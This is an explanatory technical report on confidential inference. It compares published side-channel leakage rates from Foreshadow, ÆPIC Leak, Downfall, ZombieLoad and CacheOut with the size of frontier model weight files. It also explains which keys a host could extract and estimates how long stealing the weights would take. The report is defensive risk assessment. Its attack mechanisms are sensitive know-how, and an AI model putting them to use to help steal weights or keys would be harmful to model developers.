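# Side-channel leakage rates compared with the size of frontier model weights

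## How an enclave protects a model, and which keys it depends on

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that lets an observer infer its secret data. Researchers have used side channels many times to break enclaves, the regions of memory and execution that a processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. They usually publish a leakage rate for each attack, which is the number of bytes they recovered per second. Companies now run large AI models under this kind of hardware isolation on machines they don't own, so they have to judge whether such a leak would let the machine's owner steal the model.

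A thief would want the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them and the model's code can run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the size of the largest models as hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Every calculation below uses a 600 GB weight file, which holds 600 billion parameters at one byte each.

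### Why the weights sit on someone else's machine

A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can keep the weights on its own servers, but some customers refuse that arrangement because their data would leave the premises. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of GPUs, the processors that run large models, has published a reference architecture for this case. The developer wants to hide the weights, while the customer wants to process its data in a building or cloud account it controls. Handing over open weights would satisfy only the customer. Hardware isolation lets the customer host a model that it cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two more reasons for a developer to run its model outside its own servers: renting capacity from cloud companies and placing models close to users to cut network delay. The model developer Cohere already sells such a service. According to its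 *Confidential Computing Primer*, Cohere runs the model inside an isolated virtual machine whose memory the cloud operator cannot read.

The attacker is the host, meaning both the machine and the party that controls it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker has complete control of every machine involved, the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attacker for a server with GPUs. This attacker may control the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), read the system memory, record and alter the traffic between processor and GPU, load other firmware onto the GPU, or pull the card out of the machine. The paper excludes only denial of service and the most demanding physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe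 the memory inside.

NVIDIA calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure owner the biggest risk for model providers, but its *Trust & Threat Model* lists side channels and physical attack among the things the architecture does not protect against. An infrastructure owner can open the server cabinet, so the developer has to assess those two risks for itself.

### From the disk to the GPU

Hardware isolation of this kind is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), where the word enclave comes from, isolate a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, usually called a confidential virtual machine. Confidential inference on GPUs uses these virtual machines. The validated set-up in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, for example, pairs AMD SEV-SNP with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. A leakage rate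 measured against SGX therefore needs to be checked before it is applied to such a machine.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer encrypts the weight file, builds and signs the virtual machine image, and then deposits the decryption key with a key server, along with a policy for its release. The encrypted file can be included in the image, kept on attached storage, or sent over the network after the virtual machine starts. In all three cases the host has the ciphertext and can copy it. Everyone can also inspect the program that will decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against putting any developer secrets in the image, since the host could find them by taking the image apart.

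The host then starts the virtual machine, and the hardware computes hashes, called measurements, of what the machine loads. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, these measurements cover the bootloader, kernel, drivers and inference server, so a change to any of them changes the result. In the next step, attestation, a verifier outside the machine sends a fresh random number, and a small program in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, bound to that number. The verifier compares the evidence with the values the developer approved. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and old evidence, which it can detect because old evidence is not bound to the new number.

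If the check succeeds, the key server sends the weight key to the enclave through the host's own network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to keep the host from reading it. The enclave generates a one-time key pair and puts the public key in its attestation document, and the server encrypts the weight key with that public key. Only the enclave that generated the pair can decrypt it. The enclave keeps the weight key in protected memory and never writes it to disk, as the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) prescribes.

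The program in the virtual machine can now decrypt the file into the machine's private memory, which the processor encrypts on its way out to the memory chips. The GPU cannot read that memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again, under session keys agreed with the GPU, and places them in a staging buffer that the host can also see. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. A firewall keeps the host out of that region and away from most of the GPU's control registers. Acting as the host, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register window of an H100, a Hopper GPU. With protection on, 99.78 percent of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what these contain.

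Once loaded, the weights stay in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes them as a read-only store that the GPU reads on every pass through the model until the service stops. They can spend far less time in the processor's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports encrypted copies from processor to GPU at about 10 GB per second for each B200, a Blackwell GPU with 183 GB of usable memory. The reference model needs at least four of these. If the copies run in parallel at full speed, loading takes 15 seconds with four GPUs, each receiving 150 GB, and 7.5 seconds with eight. Reading and decrypting the file takes additional time. One core of the test machine ran the usual encryption at no more than 13.9 GB per second, a rate at which 600 GB takes 43 seconds, though more cores would shorten this. Asad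 and Grunseid did not time a real start, so these figures are minimums.

| Where the weights are | In what form | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Host's disk or cloud storage | Ciphertext under the weight key | Before, during and after the service |
| Private memory of the virtual machine | Plaintext for programs inside it; ciphertext on the memory chips | Seconds to minutes while loading; until shutdown if a temporary copy remains |
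| Staging buffer, visible to the host | Ciphertext under session keys | While loading |
| GPU memory | Plaintext for programs on the GPU | As long as the service runs |

NVIDIA's design allows the temporary copy in the second row. The design lets readable files stay in the virtual machine's protected temporary storage and clears them only at shutdown. If the developer deletes them earlier, a leak in the main processor has little time to expose the weights. However, the host can restart the machine, and each restart that passes attestation brings the key and the weights back through the processor's memory.

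Sources disagree about whether GPU memory chips hold plaintext. Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control access to this memory without encrypting it. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), that is true of the H100, but the B100, an early Blackwell model, adds memory encryption. At the time, no cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode, and it seems safer to plan for unencrypted memory. Encryption matters against an attacker who can probe the memory chips directly, but a program that got past the firewall would read plaintext either way, because the GPU has to compute on it.

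### The three keys

The weight key is the symmetric key that decrypts the stored weights. It is 16 bytes long if the developer encrypts them with AES-128, or 32 bytes with AES-256. One copy stays with the key server, which may run at the cloud company, on the developer's own premises or inside its own enclave. Another copy stays in the virtual machine's protected memory from when the server releases it until the program erases it. Many systems also encrypt the weight key under a second key that never leaves the server, and store the encrypted weight key next to the weights file. The server decrypts it on request, so the enclave still receives the same 16 or 32 bytes.

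An SGX enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it can use a sealing key to encrypt data, store it on the host's disk and read it back later. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains how the key is derived. Each processor contains a master secret that only its key-derivation hardware can use. When an enclave requests a sealing key, the hardware computes one from that secret and either the enclave's exact code or the identity of its developer. If the key is based on the code, only the same enclave on the same processor can derive it again. If it is based on the developer, any of that developer's enclaves on that processor can. The key is 16 bytes long and is in the enclave's memory while the enclave uses it. An SGX program that received a weight key might seal it to avoid requesting it from the server at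 every start. TDX has no sealing function, as *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) points out.

The attestation key signs the evidence that a machine runs a given program inside a genuine enclave. It is the private half of a key pair, 32 bytes long in Intel's current scheme for SGX and 48 in AMD's for SEV-SNP. On an SGX machine it belongs to the quoting enclave, a program that Intel wrote and signed, which stores the key sealed on the host's disk between uses. GPUs have attestation keys too. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each chip at manufacture, and according to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Anyone who holds an attestation key can forge the evidence a key server relies on, so the key can endanger weights even though it doesn't encrypt them.

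Besides these three, there are the session keys, which the virtual machine and GPU negotiate anew for each session. An H100 has 32 of them for its copy engines alone. The host can see the staging buffer, so it could record the whole encrypted transfer of the weights while the service starts. The right session key would then decrypt that recording, just as the weight key decrypts the file. This follows from the design, but it is harder for the thief, who needs both the recording and a key from the same session.

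### Encryption that repeats itself

The processor also encrypts an enclave's working memory, with a key that software never sees. Deterministic memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Suppose an enclave goes through a secret key bit by bit, each time writing the current bit, and nothing else, to the same place in memory. A host that taps the memory bus records one ciphertext for every 0 and another for every 1. It cannot decrypt either of them, but their order leaves only two candidates for the key, which differ in every bit, and the host can try both.

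Intel's original SGX, on client processors, did not have this weakness. Its memory encryption engine mixed a counter into the encryption, so writing the same value twice gave two different ciphertexts. As Kisand and Randmets describe, an observer could not tell whether two encrypted values were equal, and the processor could detect if an old value had been put back. Counters take up memory and slow every access, and Intel dropped them on its newer server processors, where enclaves can be far larger. These processors encrypt both SGX enclaves and TDX virtual machines with TME-MK, which is deterministic and whose designers placed replay of old data by a physical attacker out of scope. Borrello, Kogler and colleagues report in *ÆPIC Leak* that Intel has since deprecated SGX on client processors and kept it on server Xeons. A data centre buying SGX today therefore gets the version with weaker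 protection against physical attackers.

### Two ways to take the model

A host that has found a leak can try to read the weights as they pass through memory. It would have to extract 600 GB while the plaintext is within reach, with few enough errors that the model still works. Alternatively, it can try to extract the weight key, which is at most 32 bytes, or about one part in 19 billion of the file. The key is enough because the host has had the encrypted weights on its own disk from the start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can also keep the encrypted copy for years and wait for a key to become available. How much a given leak threatens the model depends on which of the two the host can extract through it.

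## Read what a published leakage rate measures

Whichever of the two the host wants, it has to get the bytes out through a flaw in the processor. Published leakage rates for Intel processors range from a few hundredths of a byte per second to almost 40,000 bytes per second. Much of that spread comes from how each team built its test. A developer has to find out what the team counted before applying a figure to its own machines.

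### One byte, 256 timings

Each processor core keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. The first, the L1 cache, typically holds 32 KB in 64-byte lines. Enclave data is in plaintext there, and only access checks stop other programs from reading it.

Most of the leaks below get past those checks through transient execution. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether it should run them. If a check fails, the processor cancels the instructions and discards their results, but it does not undo every side effect, and any lines they brought into the cache stay there. In a transient-execution attack, the attacker makes the processor handle secret data in instructions it later cancels, then reads the traces they left in the cache.

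Foreshadow, published by Van Bulck and colleagues in 2018, is the clearest example. The attack reads data out of an SGX enclave one byte at a time, in three steps. First, the attacker gets the enclave's data into the L1 cache. A host can do this without running the enclave, because SGX relies on the operating system to move encrypted 4 KB enclave pages in and out of protected memory. When a page comes back in, the processor decrypts it, and the whole page ends up in L1 as plaintext.

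Next, the attacker withdraws access to that page and tries to read a byte of it anyway. The read fails, but before the processor handles the failure, it passes the byte from L1 to the instructions that follow. Those instructions use the byte to choose which slot to read in an array of 256 slots, one for each possible byte value. The attacker has already cleared the array from the cache. If the byte is 65, slot 65 enters the cache. The processor then cancels the instructions, and the attacker times a read from every slot. One read is much faster than the rest, and that slot's number is the secret byte.

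To recover eight bits, the attacker clears 256 slots, provokes one failed read and makes 256 timed reads. Van Bulck and colleagues report that they could read an enclave's entire memory this way, but their 2019 article gives no speed. Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues met the same bottleneck in their 2019 attack, *ZombieLoad*. Its cancelled instructions could work on a load of up to 32 bytes, but the attack leaked only one byte of it through the cache, because even one byte takes 256 timed reads.

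In *Downfall*, made public in August 2023, Moghimi raised the limit on how much data could leak at once by giving each byte its own set of 256 slots. On an Intel Tiger Lake laptop processor, he leaked up to 22 bytes at once, and most successful attempts yielded between 16 and 21.

Unlike Foreshadow, Downfall takes its data from a buffer that the processor uses while running gather, an instruction that collects values from scattered memory addresses into one wide register. The two threads that an Intel core can run side by side (hyperthreading) share this buffer. When the attacker's own gather stalls or fails, the processor may give it data that another program left there. The attacker then encodes that data in the cache slots, as in Foreshadow.

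Moghimi tested about 15,500 instruction variants to see which ones fill the buffer, and 47 percent of them leaked. The leaking ones include wide memory reads, fast memory copies and the processor's built-in AES instructions. A program that decrypts a weight file and copies it into place would normally use all three.

### What repetition buys

ÆPIC Leak (2022) reads data directly, without slots or timing. Every core has an interrupt controller whose registers the operating system can read like memory, and Intel leaves parts of those registers undefined. On the affected chips, reading an undefined part returns old data from a buffer between the second and third levels of cache, and that data can belong to an enclave. Borrello and colleagues got four bytes from each read and measured 437 clock cycles per read. On a processor running at only 1 GHz, that would be about 9 MB per second.

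Their published rates are thousands of times lower, because the attacker can't ask for a particular piece of data. Every value that comes back was really in the buffer, but it may belong to the operating system or to some other program. The team separates the enclave's data from the rest in stages:

- The host keeps swapping the enclave page it wants out of protected memory and back in, so that the decrypted content passes through the buffer again and again.
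- A second thread keeps working through blank memory at the same position within the page. This makes the wanted line stay in the buffer longer. The team suspects that the processor skips writing lines full of zeros, but could not confirm it.
- The host samples the line many times, then samples the line at the same position in a different page. It drops the values that turn up about equally often in both and takes the most frequent of those that are left.

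The evaluation used a test enclave that filled a page with random numbers. The enclave ran in debug mode so that the team could compare the leaked data with the true content. With 2,000 repetitions for each cache line, the attack read 334.8 bytes per second with an average error rate of 7.8 percent. With 200 repetitions, it read 1.76 kB per second, and the error rate rose to 16.0 percent. Both results are averages over 100 measurements on a Core i5-1035G1, a laptop chip. The team also found the flaw in a server chip, the Xeon Platinum 8375C, but these rates come from the laptop chip. Debug mode does not seem to have improved the results, because the team saw no difference in leakage between debug and production enclaves.

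A tenfold cut in repetitions made the attack only 5.3 times faster, so repetition doesn't account for all of the time. If the time per byte has a fixed part and a part proportional to the number of repetitions, the two measurements put the fixed part at about 0.3 milliseconds. The same set-up would then level off near 3.3 kB per second, however few samples it took. This estimate rests on only two measurements, but it suggests that an attacker can't get a much higher rate from this program just by accepting more errors.

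The faster setting still leaks nearly five times as many correct bytes per second as the slower, more accurate one, about 1,480 against 309. But the attacker does not know which bytes are correct. Reading everything twice and comparing the results would help if the errors fell in different places each time, and would help much less if a busy program kept causing errors in the same lines.

Repeating the attack does not recover the bytes it misses. Valid register contents overwrite the first four bytes of every 16, which leaves 48 bytes of a 64-byte line, and only every second line leaks. The attack therefore reaches 48 of every 128 bytes, or 37.5 percent of a page, and would miss 375 GB of the 600 GB reference model. Borrello and colleagues describe how the host can recover some of the remainder by interrupting the enclave during a memory copy and reading the registers that the processor saves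 at the interruption. This recovers half of the data that a common copy routine moves, but it requires stopping the enclave repeatedly.

A true statement about speed can also mislead. ÆPIC Leak can reach 1,536 bytes of one page, which takes 4.6 seconds at the careful setting and 0.9 seconds at the hasty one. It would be accurate to write that the attack dumps enclave memory in under a second, but that would describe a single 4 KB page with five eighths of its bytes missing and one in six of the rest wrong.

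Errors on this scale also occur outside test enclaves. In *SGAxe* (2020), van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin attacked Intel's own quoting enclave on a fully updated desktop Core i9-9900K. They tried to extract 176 bytes of AES round keys, which the cipher derives from its main key. Over five runs they recovered an average of 148.6 bytes correctly, an error rate of about 16 percent. They could correct the errors because each round key is computed from the one before it, so a wrong byte breaks the pattern. Weights are not computed from one another in this way, so a thief who copied them with the same error rate would have no comparable way to find the wrong bytes.

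### Who sends the data

Many of the highest published rates come from covert-channel tests, in which researchers write both the sending and receiving programs. The sender repeats whatever operation leaks best, using data that is easy to recognise, and the receiver collects it. Such a test proves that a leak exists and usually shows its maximum rate, but an enclave loading a model isn't designed to leak data.

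Moghimi ran his covert channels between two processes for 60 seconds each, on four processors, with four kinds of sending operation and three kinds of receiver. The table gives the fastest receiver's rate in each case, in bytes per second.

| Processor | Wide memory read | Fast memory copy | AES instruction | Register save and restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger Lake laptop (Core i7-1165G7) | 5,870.3 | 3,318.15 | 1,763.57 | 1,465.13 |
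| Ice Lake server (Xeon Silver 4314) | 6.25 | 58.13 | 7.42 | 3.05 |
| Cascade Lake server (Xeon Gold 6230) | 2,424.83 | 2,569.78 | 1,395.7 | 1,209.13 |
| Kaby Lake laptop (Core i7-8650U) | 26.45 | 70.2 | 2.03 | 0.1 |

The best leakage rate on the Tiger Lake chip is a hundred times the best rate on the Ice Lake server. Moghimi developed the attack on the Tiger Lake machine and tuned its timing there, so the gap doesn't establish a difference between the chips themselves. He calls the Ice Lake result an anomaly, since that chip leaked similar eight-byte pieces, and he did not investigate the cause. Another researcher who tuned the attack for the server might well get a much higher rate.

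Data also leaks much more slowly from an unwilling victim than from a willing sender. On the same Tiger Lake chip, Moghimi read memory belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while the kernel ran a module he had written for the purpose. The module copied data using a kind of code common in the real kernel. He recovered 128 bytes in 1.04 seconds with one version of the code, and 238 bytes in 1.37 and 1.58 seconds with two others. These rates, between 120 and 175 bytes per second, are about 34 to 48 times slower than the covert channel. A willing sender can fill the whole buffer with its message, but in a real program other operations fill part of it. The attacker can therefore count on only four or eight consecutive bytes at a time and has to join the pieces by matching their overlapping ends.

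The highest rate in *Downfall*, 8,734.3 bytes per second, comes from a variant in which the attacker leaves false values in the shared buffer. A victim that runs gather briefly uses those values as memory addresses, reads data it was not meant to access, and leaks that data through the cache. Moghimi wrote the victim program to contain the necessary sequence of instructions and arranged its memory so that the gather would reliably pick up the false values. The data came from an ordinary process on the Tiger Lake laptop. The rate for a program that was not built to be vulnerable depends on whether it contains a usable sequence, a question Moghimi leaves to later work.

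His test against SGX gives no bulk rate. He used a Kaby Lake chip with hyperthreading switched off and the latest microcode, the processor's updatable internal code. An enclave loaded a known pattern into its registers, and the host repeatedly interrupted it at the same point, so that the processor kept saving and restoring the same registers. The pattern leaked, but the only rate that can be calculated from his SGX work is 0.4 bytes per second, for a 16-byte sealing key extracted in 40 seconds.

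That rate is slow, but it is faster than the 0.1 bytes per second that the register route carried between two ordinary processes on a Kaby Lake chip. Leakage from an enclave can therefore exceed a covert-channel figure, because a host that controls the operating system can freeze its victim and replay the same moment any number of times, which an ordinary process cannot do.

### The same value, over and over

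ZombieLoad has the highest rate among these figures, at 39.66 kB per second. It exploits the fill buffer, which data passes through between the L1 cache and the rest of memory. When the processor has to reissue a load, the load may briefly receive an old value that the other thread on the core left in this buffer.

Schwarz and colleagues measured the speed on a Core i7-8650U. One thread kept reading one specific value while the attack ran on the other thread for ten seconds, and the team counted how often it recovered that value and how often it got something else. They repeated this 1,000 times for each way of provoking the faulty load:

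| Way of provoking the load | Rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict inside a memory transaction | 39.66 kB/s | 99.99% |
| Page-table update, with transactions hiding the error | 7.73 kB/s | 76.28% |
| Read from a kernel address, with transactions hiding the error | 5.30 kB/s | 85.74% |
| Page-table update, with ordinary error handling | 0.08 kB/s | 52.7% |

The fastest and slowest methods differ by a factor of 500 on one machine. The fastest depends on TSX, an Intel feature that lets a program group several memory operations into a transaction that either completes or has no effect. Moghimi's covert channels on the same processor model never exceeded 70.2 bytes per second. The processor model is therefore a poor predictor of how fast a future attack on it will be.

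The rate of 39.66 kB per second was also measured on a single value that the researchers already knew. To send a message, the sender has to change the value, and the receiver has to distinguish the message from everything else that passes through the buffer. Schwarz and colleagues built such a channel between two virtual machines. They sent each byte with a checksum and a sequence number so that the receiver could discard stray values and put the rest in order. In the laboratory, the channel transmitted without errors at 26.8 kbit per second, or 3.35 kB per second. In a public cloud, on an older processor without TSX, it reached 1.99 kbit per second, or about 250 bytes per second.

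The sequence number matters more for the theft of weights than the speed does. An attacker using ZombieLoad can choose a position within a 64-byte line but not the line's address, and sees whatever the other thread is reading or writing at the time. Weights in an enclave's memory are unlabeled, so a thief who sampled them this way would have to work out where in 600 GB each byte belonged.

*CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) removes this limit. The researchers found that data pushed out of the L1 cache sometimes passes through the fill buffer. An attacker can therefore force out a chosen line, read it from the buffer, and choose the position within the line. Repeating this across the whole cache recovers complete 4 KB pages with every byte in its place. The researchers used the attack to read an image from an idle SGX enclave and the weights of a neural network from another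 process outside SGX.

In the speed test, a victim program accessed a known location in the cache while the attacker tried 10,000 times to recover the value. The rate counts only correct recoveries. It peaked at 2,918 bytes per second when the victim read the data. This is the reported 2.85 KiB per second (a KiB is 1,024 bytes).

They also tested an instruction that Intel had repurposed to clear the leaky buffers as a defence against earlier attacks. When the attacker ran this instruction at the right moment, it cleared unrelated data from the buffer. The leakage rate for data that the victim wrote on the neighbouring thread rose from 343 to 2,434 bytes per second. The rate rose from 27 to 81 when attacker and victim took turns on one thread, as they must when hyperthreading is off. It fell from 2,918 to 1,834 for data that the victim read on the neighbouring thread.

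Schwarz and colleagues had already noticed that some data still leaked past the clearing instruction, at 0.1 bytes per second, which they called negligible. CacheOut deliberately attacked the same path and leaked data about 29,000 times faster. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a leak is harmless if the researchers who measured it were studying something else. The same caution applies to the 58 bytes per second from the Ice Lake server.

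### The rates side by side

The table leaves out Foreshadow because Van Bulck and colleagues give no speed for it. The last column gives the status of Intel's fix when the researchers published.

| Attack and rate | What the test read | Cooperating sender | Errors | Coverage | Processor | Fix at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ÆPIC Leak, 334.8 B/s | Random data in a test enclave | No | 7.8% | 37.5% of a page | Core i5-1035G1 | In preparation |
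| ÆPIC Leak, 1.76 kB/s | The same, with a tenth of the repetitions | No | 16.0% | 37.5% of a page | Core i5-1035G1 | In preparation |
| Downfall, 5,870.3 B/s | Data sent between two processes | Yes | Not given | Sender's choice | Core i7-1165G7 | Microcode update promised |
| Downfall, 58.13 B/s | Data sent between two processes | Yes | Not given | Sender's choice | Xeon Silver 4314 | Microcode update promised |
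| Downfall, 8,734.3 B/s | Memory of a purpose-built victim | In effect | Not given | Addresses the attacker chooses | Core i7-1165G7 | Microcode update promised |
| Downfall, 120 to 175 B/s | Kernel memory, through a purpose-built module | In part | Not given | Passages of 128 and 238 bytes | Core i7-1165G7 | Microcode update promised |
| ZombieLoad, 0.08 to 39.66 kB/s | One known value, read repeatedly | In effect | 0.01% to 47.3% | One value | Core i7-8650U | Incomplete |
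| ZombieLoad, 3.35 kB/s | Message between two virtual machines | Yes | None | Sender's choice | Core i7-8650U | Incomplete |
| ZombieLoad, 0.25 kB/s | The same, in a public cloud | Yes | None | Sender's choice | Xeon E5-2670 | Incomplete |
| CacheOut, 27 to 2,918 B/s | A value at a known place in the cache | In effect | Counts only correct values | One location; whole pages possible | Intel chips with TSX | Microcode update due June 2020 |

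Only the two ÆPIC Leak rows give a bulk rate for reading data the attacker did not already know from inside an enclave, and only they state both an error rate and a coverage for such data. The best-documented figure for reading enclave memory is 334.8 bytes per second at 7.8 percent errors. The other ÆPIC Leak figure, 1.76 kB per second, is faster but has more errors. The rows with higher rates show how fast a leak might be with help that an attacker would not get from a real enclave.

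### Questions to ask of a quoted rate

New attacks will be published with new leakage rates, often quoted in headlines without the conditions under which they were measured. The answers to the following questions are usually enough to judge how much a rate matters for a model on someone else's machine.

- What does the unit count? Rates appear in bits and in bytes, and in thousands of 1,000 or of 1,024. Moghimi's 5,870.3 bytes per second appears in his introduction as 5.7 kB per second, and the 26.8 in the ZombieLoad paper is in kilobits, which makes it eight times smaller than it looks. A rate may also count every byte that arrives or only the correct ones.

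- Did the attacker know the data beforehand? If so, the researchers could recognise a success at once. A thief has to decide between competing candidates for each byte, which takes repetition.

- Can the attacker choose the address, and does the data have to move? Foreshadow, ÆPIC Leak and CacheOut can read a page that an enclave has left lying in memory, in order and with no time limit as long as the page stays there. ZombieLoad only catches data while the victim is using it. Downfall mostly does too, although Moghimi found copy instructions that pull neighbouring data into the buffer without the program asking for it.

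- Which bytes are missing or wrong, and can the thief tell? A random error rate and a fixed gap call for different remedies. Re-reading may reduce the first. It does nothing for the second.

- Whose processor was it, and which kind of isolation? All the rates in the table come from Intel chips. Borrello and colleagues tested AMD processors from the first Zen generation to Zen 3 and found none that had the ÆPIC flaw, and Moghimi's preliminary tests on Zen 2 showed no sign of Downfall. Neither rate therefore carries over to the SEV-SNP machines in NVIDIA's validated set-up. The two virtual machines in the ZombieLoad test were ordinary ones, without hardware encryption of their memory. And every rate concerns the main processor, not the GPU memory that holds the weights after loading.

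- How many cores did the attack use? Attacker and victim normally share one core, and the published figure describes that pair. A host owns all the cores of its server and might run several copies of an attack at once, if the enclave's work or its memory pages can be spread among them.

- Who has to apply the fix? A defence in the operating system is worthless here, because the host controls it. Intel's updates of late 2019 allowed system vendors to switch off TSX, on which the fastest ZombieLoad method and CacheOut depend, but as van Schaik and colleagues point out in *CacheOut*, the host of an SGX machine can simply switch it back on. A microcode update is different: SGX attestation covers its version number, so a key server can turn away a machine that lacks the update.

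- Is the processor really free of the flaw, or only of the last one? Intel states that its Alder Lake, Raptor Lake and Sapphire Rapids chips do not have the Downfall flaw. Alder Lake has the ÆPIC flaw, though, while the Tiger Lake chips that leaked fastest in Moghimi's tests are free of it.

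## Work out how long copying the weights would take

To turn a leakage rate into a copying time, a developer needs to know the size of its weight file and how many leaks the host can run at once. With a single leak, most published rates give times of years or centuries. Some assumptions behind those times make copying look slower than it would be and others make it look faster, so each needs checking before anyone relies on the result.

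### The size of the file

The size of a weight file in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Developers now often publish weights at the low end of that range. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, whose trillion parameters took up 958.52 GB, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025). Four months later Moonshot released a successor with the same number of parameters in a 4-bit format, which Willison described in *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025). By the formula, that model needs about 500 GB.

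Willison also recorded the sizes of several open-weight models from 2026. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) covers Moonshot's newest model, while *DeepSeek V4* (2026), *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026) cover models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The last column shows the file size divided by the number of parameters.

| Model | Released | Parameters | File size | Bits per parameter |
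|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, preview | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 304 billion | 167 GB | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, preview | April 2026 | 284 billion | 160 GB | 4.5 |

All five files take a little more than 4 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 uses the MXFP4 format, in which every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, and the scales alone raise the average to 4.25 bits. DeepSeek V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. According to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for V4 Pro, the experts are in a 4-bit format and the other parameters are in an 8-bit one.

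Companies that keep their weights secret generally keep the file size secret too, so outsiders can't look up the size of the models most worth stealing. At 4 bits per parameter, the 600 GB reference model would have 1.2 trillion parameters. Its file is 3.6 times as large as the newer V4 Flash's, and Kimi K3's file is 2.6 times as large as the reference model's. Copying time is proportional to file size, so a developer can scale every result below to its own model, for example by doubling the results for a 1.2 TB file.

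### One leak, running without a pause

The copying time follows from a division:

time = size / (rate × number of parallel leaks)

The next table applies it to one leak that never stops, never repeats itself and delivers every byte.

| Rate of one leak | 167 GB file | 600 GB file | 1.56 TB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 B/s (Downfall, Ice Lake server) | 91 years | 327 years | 850 years |
| 334.8 B/s (ÆPIC Leak, 2,000 repetitions) | 16 years | 57 years | 148 years |
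| 1.76 kB/s (ÆPIC Leak, 200 repetitions) | 3.0 years | 10.8 years | 28 years |
| 5,870 B/s (Downfall, Tiger Lake laptop) | 329 days | 3.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 39.66 kB/s (ZombieLoad) | 49 days | 175 days | 1.2 years |

Only the two ÆPIC rows rest on tests that read unknown data out of an enclave.

The 175 days in the last row is an underestimate, because a ZombieLoad attacker can't choose which address to read. If each leaked piece came from a random place in the file, the attacker would collect many pieces more than once before getting them all. After leaking as many bytes as the file contains, the attacker would still be missing about 37 percent of it. Reducing that to 1 percent would require leaking 4.6 times the size of the file, which would take 2.2 years.

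### Bytes that never arrive and bytes that arrive wrong

ÆPIC Leak lets the attacker choose which address to read, but it reaches only 37.5 percent of each memory page. At 334.8 bytes per second, copying all the reachable bytes would take 21 years and yield 225 GB, of which about 18 GB would be wrong.

The second route that Borrello and colleagues describe reaches some of the missing bytes by catching data in a register while the enclave copies it. It yields the upper four of every eight bytes that the copy routine moves. If the copied data starts at a multiple of 16 bytes, the two routes together cover 62.5 percent of the file. But the register route suits short secrets better than bulk data, because the host would have to interrupt the enclave once for every eight bytes, or 75 billion times for the whole file. Even at one millisecond per interruption, this would add 2.4 years. That assumption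 favors the thief, since the slower ÆPIC setting spends about three milliseconds on each byte.

To estimate how much of this damage a model could tolerate, we can compare the relative error that different kinds of damage cause in a layer's output. A layer of a neural network mostly adds up inputs multiplied by weights. If the errors in the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, the expected squared error of this sum divided by the sum's expected square equals the average squared error of a weight divided by the average squared weight. The estimates below assume that the weights follow a bell curve and that the number format covers four standard deviations on either side of zero.

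| Damage to the weights | Squared error, as a share of the signal |
|---|---|
| All weights rounded to 4 bits | 2% |
| 7.8% of weights wrong, thief finds them and sets them to zero | 8% |
| 7.8% of weights replaced by random values | 49% |
| 62.5% of weights missing and set to zero | 63% |
| 16.0% of weights replaced by random values | 101% |

Rounding does little harm because it changes each weight only slightly. A wrong byte from ÆPIC Leak is another program's data, and when read as a weight it is often far larger than the one it replaces. By this estimate, an error rate of 7.8 percent damages a layer about as much as deleting half of its weights. A copy with both the gaps and the errors would have a squared error of about 81 percent in every layer, and each damaged layer's output goes into the next.

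This estimate is rough, and real models could tolerate more or less damage. Engineers delete large shares of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, but they have the whole model, remove the weights that matter least and adjust the others to compensate. The gaps in an ÆPIC copy depend on positions in memory, so important weights would be as likely to be missing as unimportant ones. A thief with enough GPUs and data might repair the damaged copy by training it further, but it is unclear how much that would save him over training a model from scratch.

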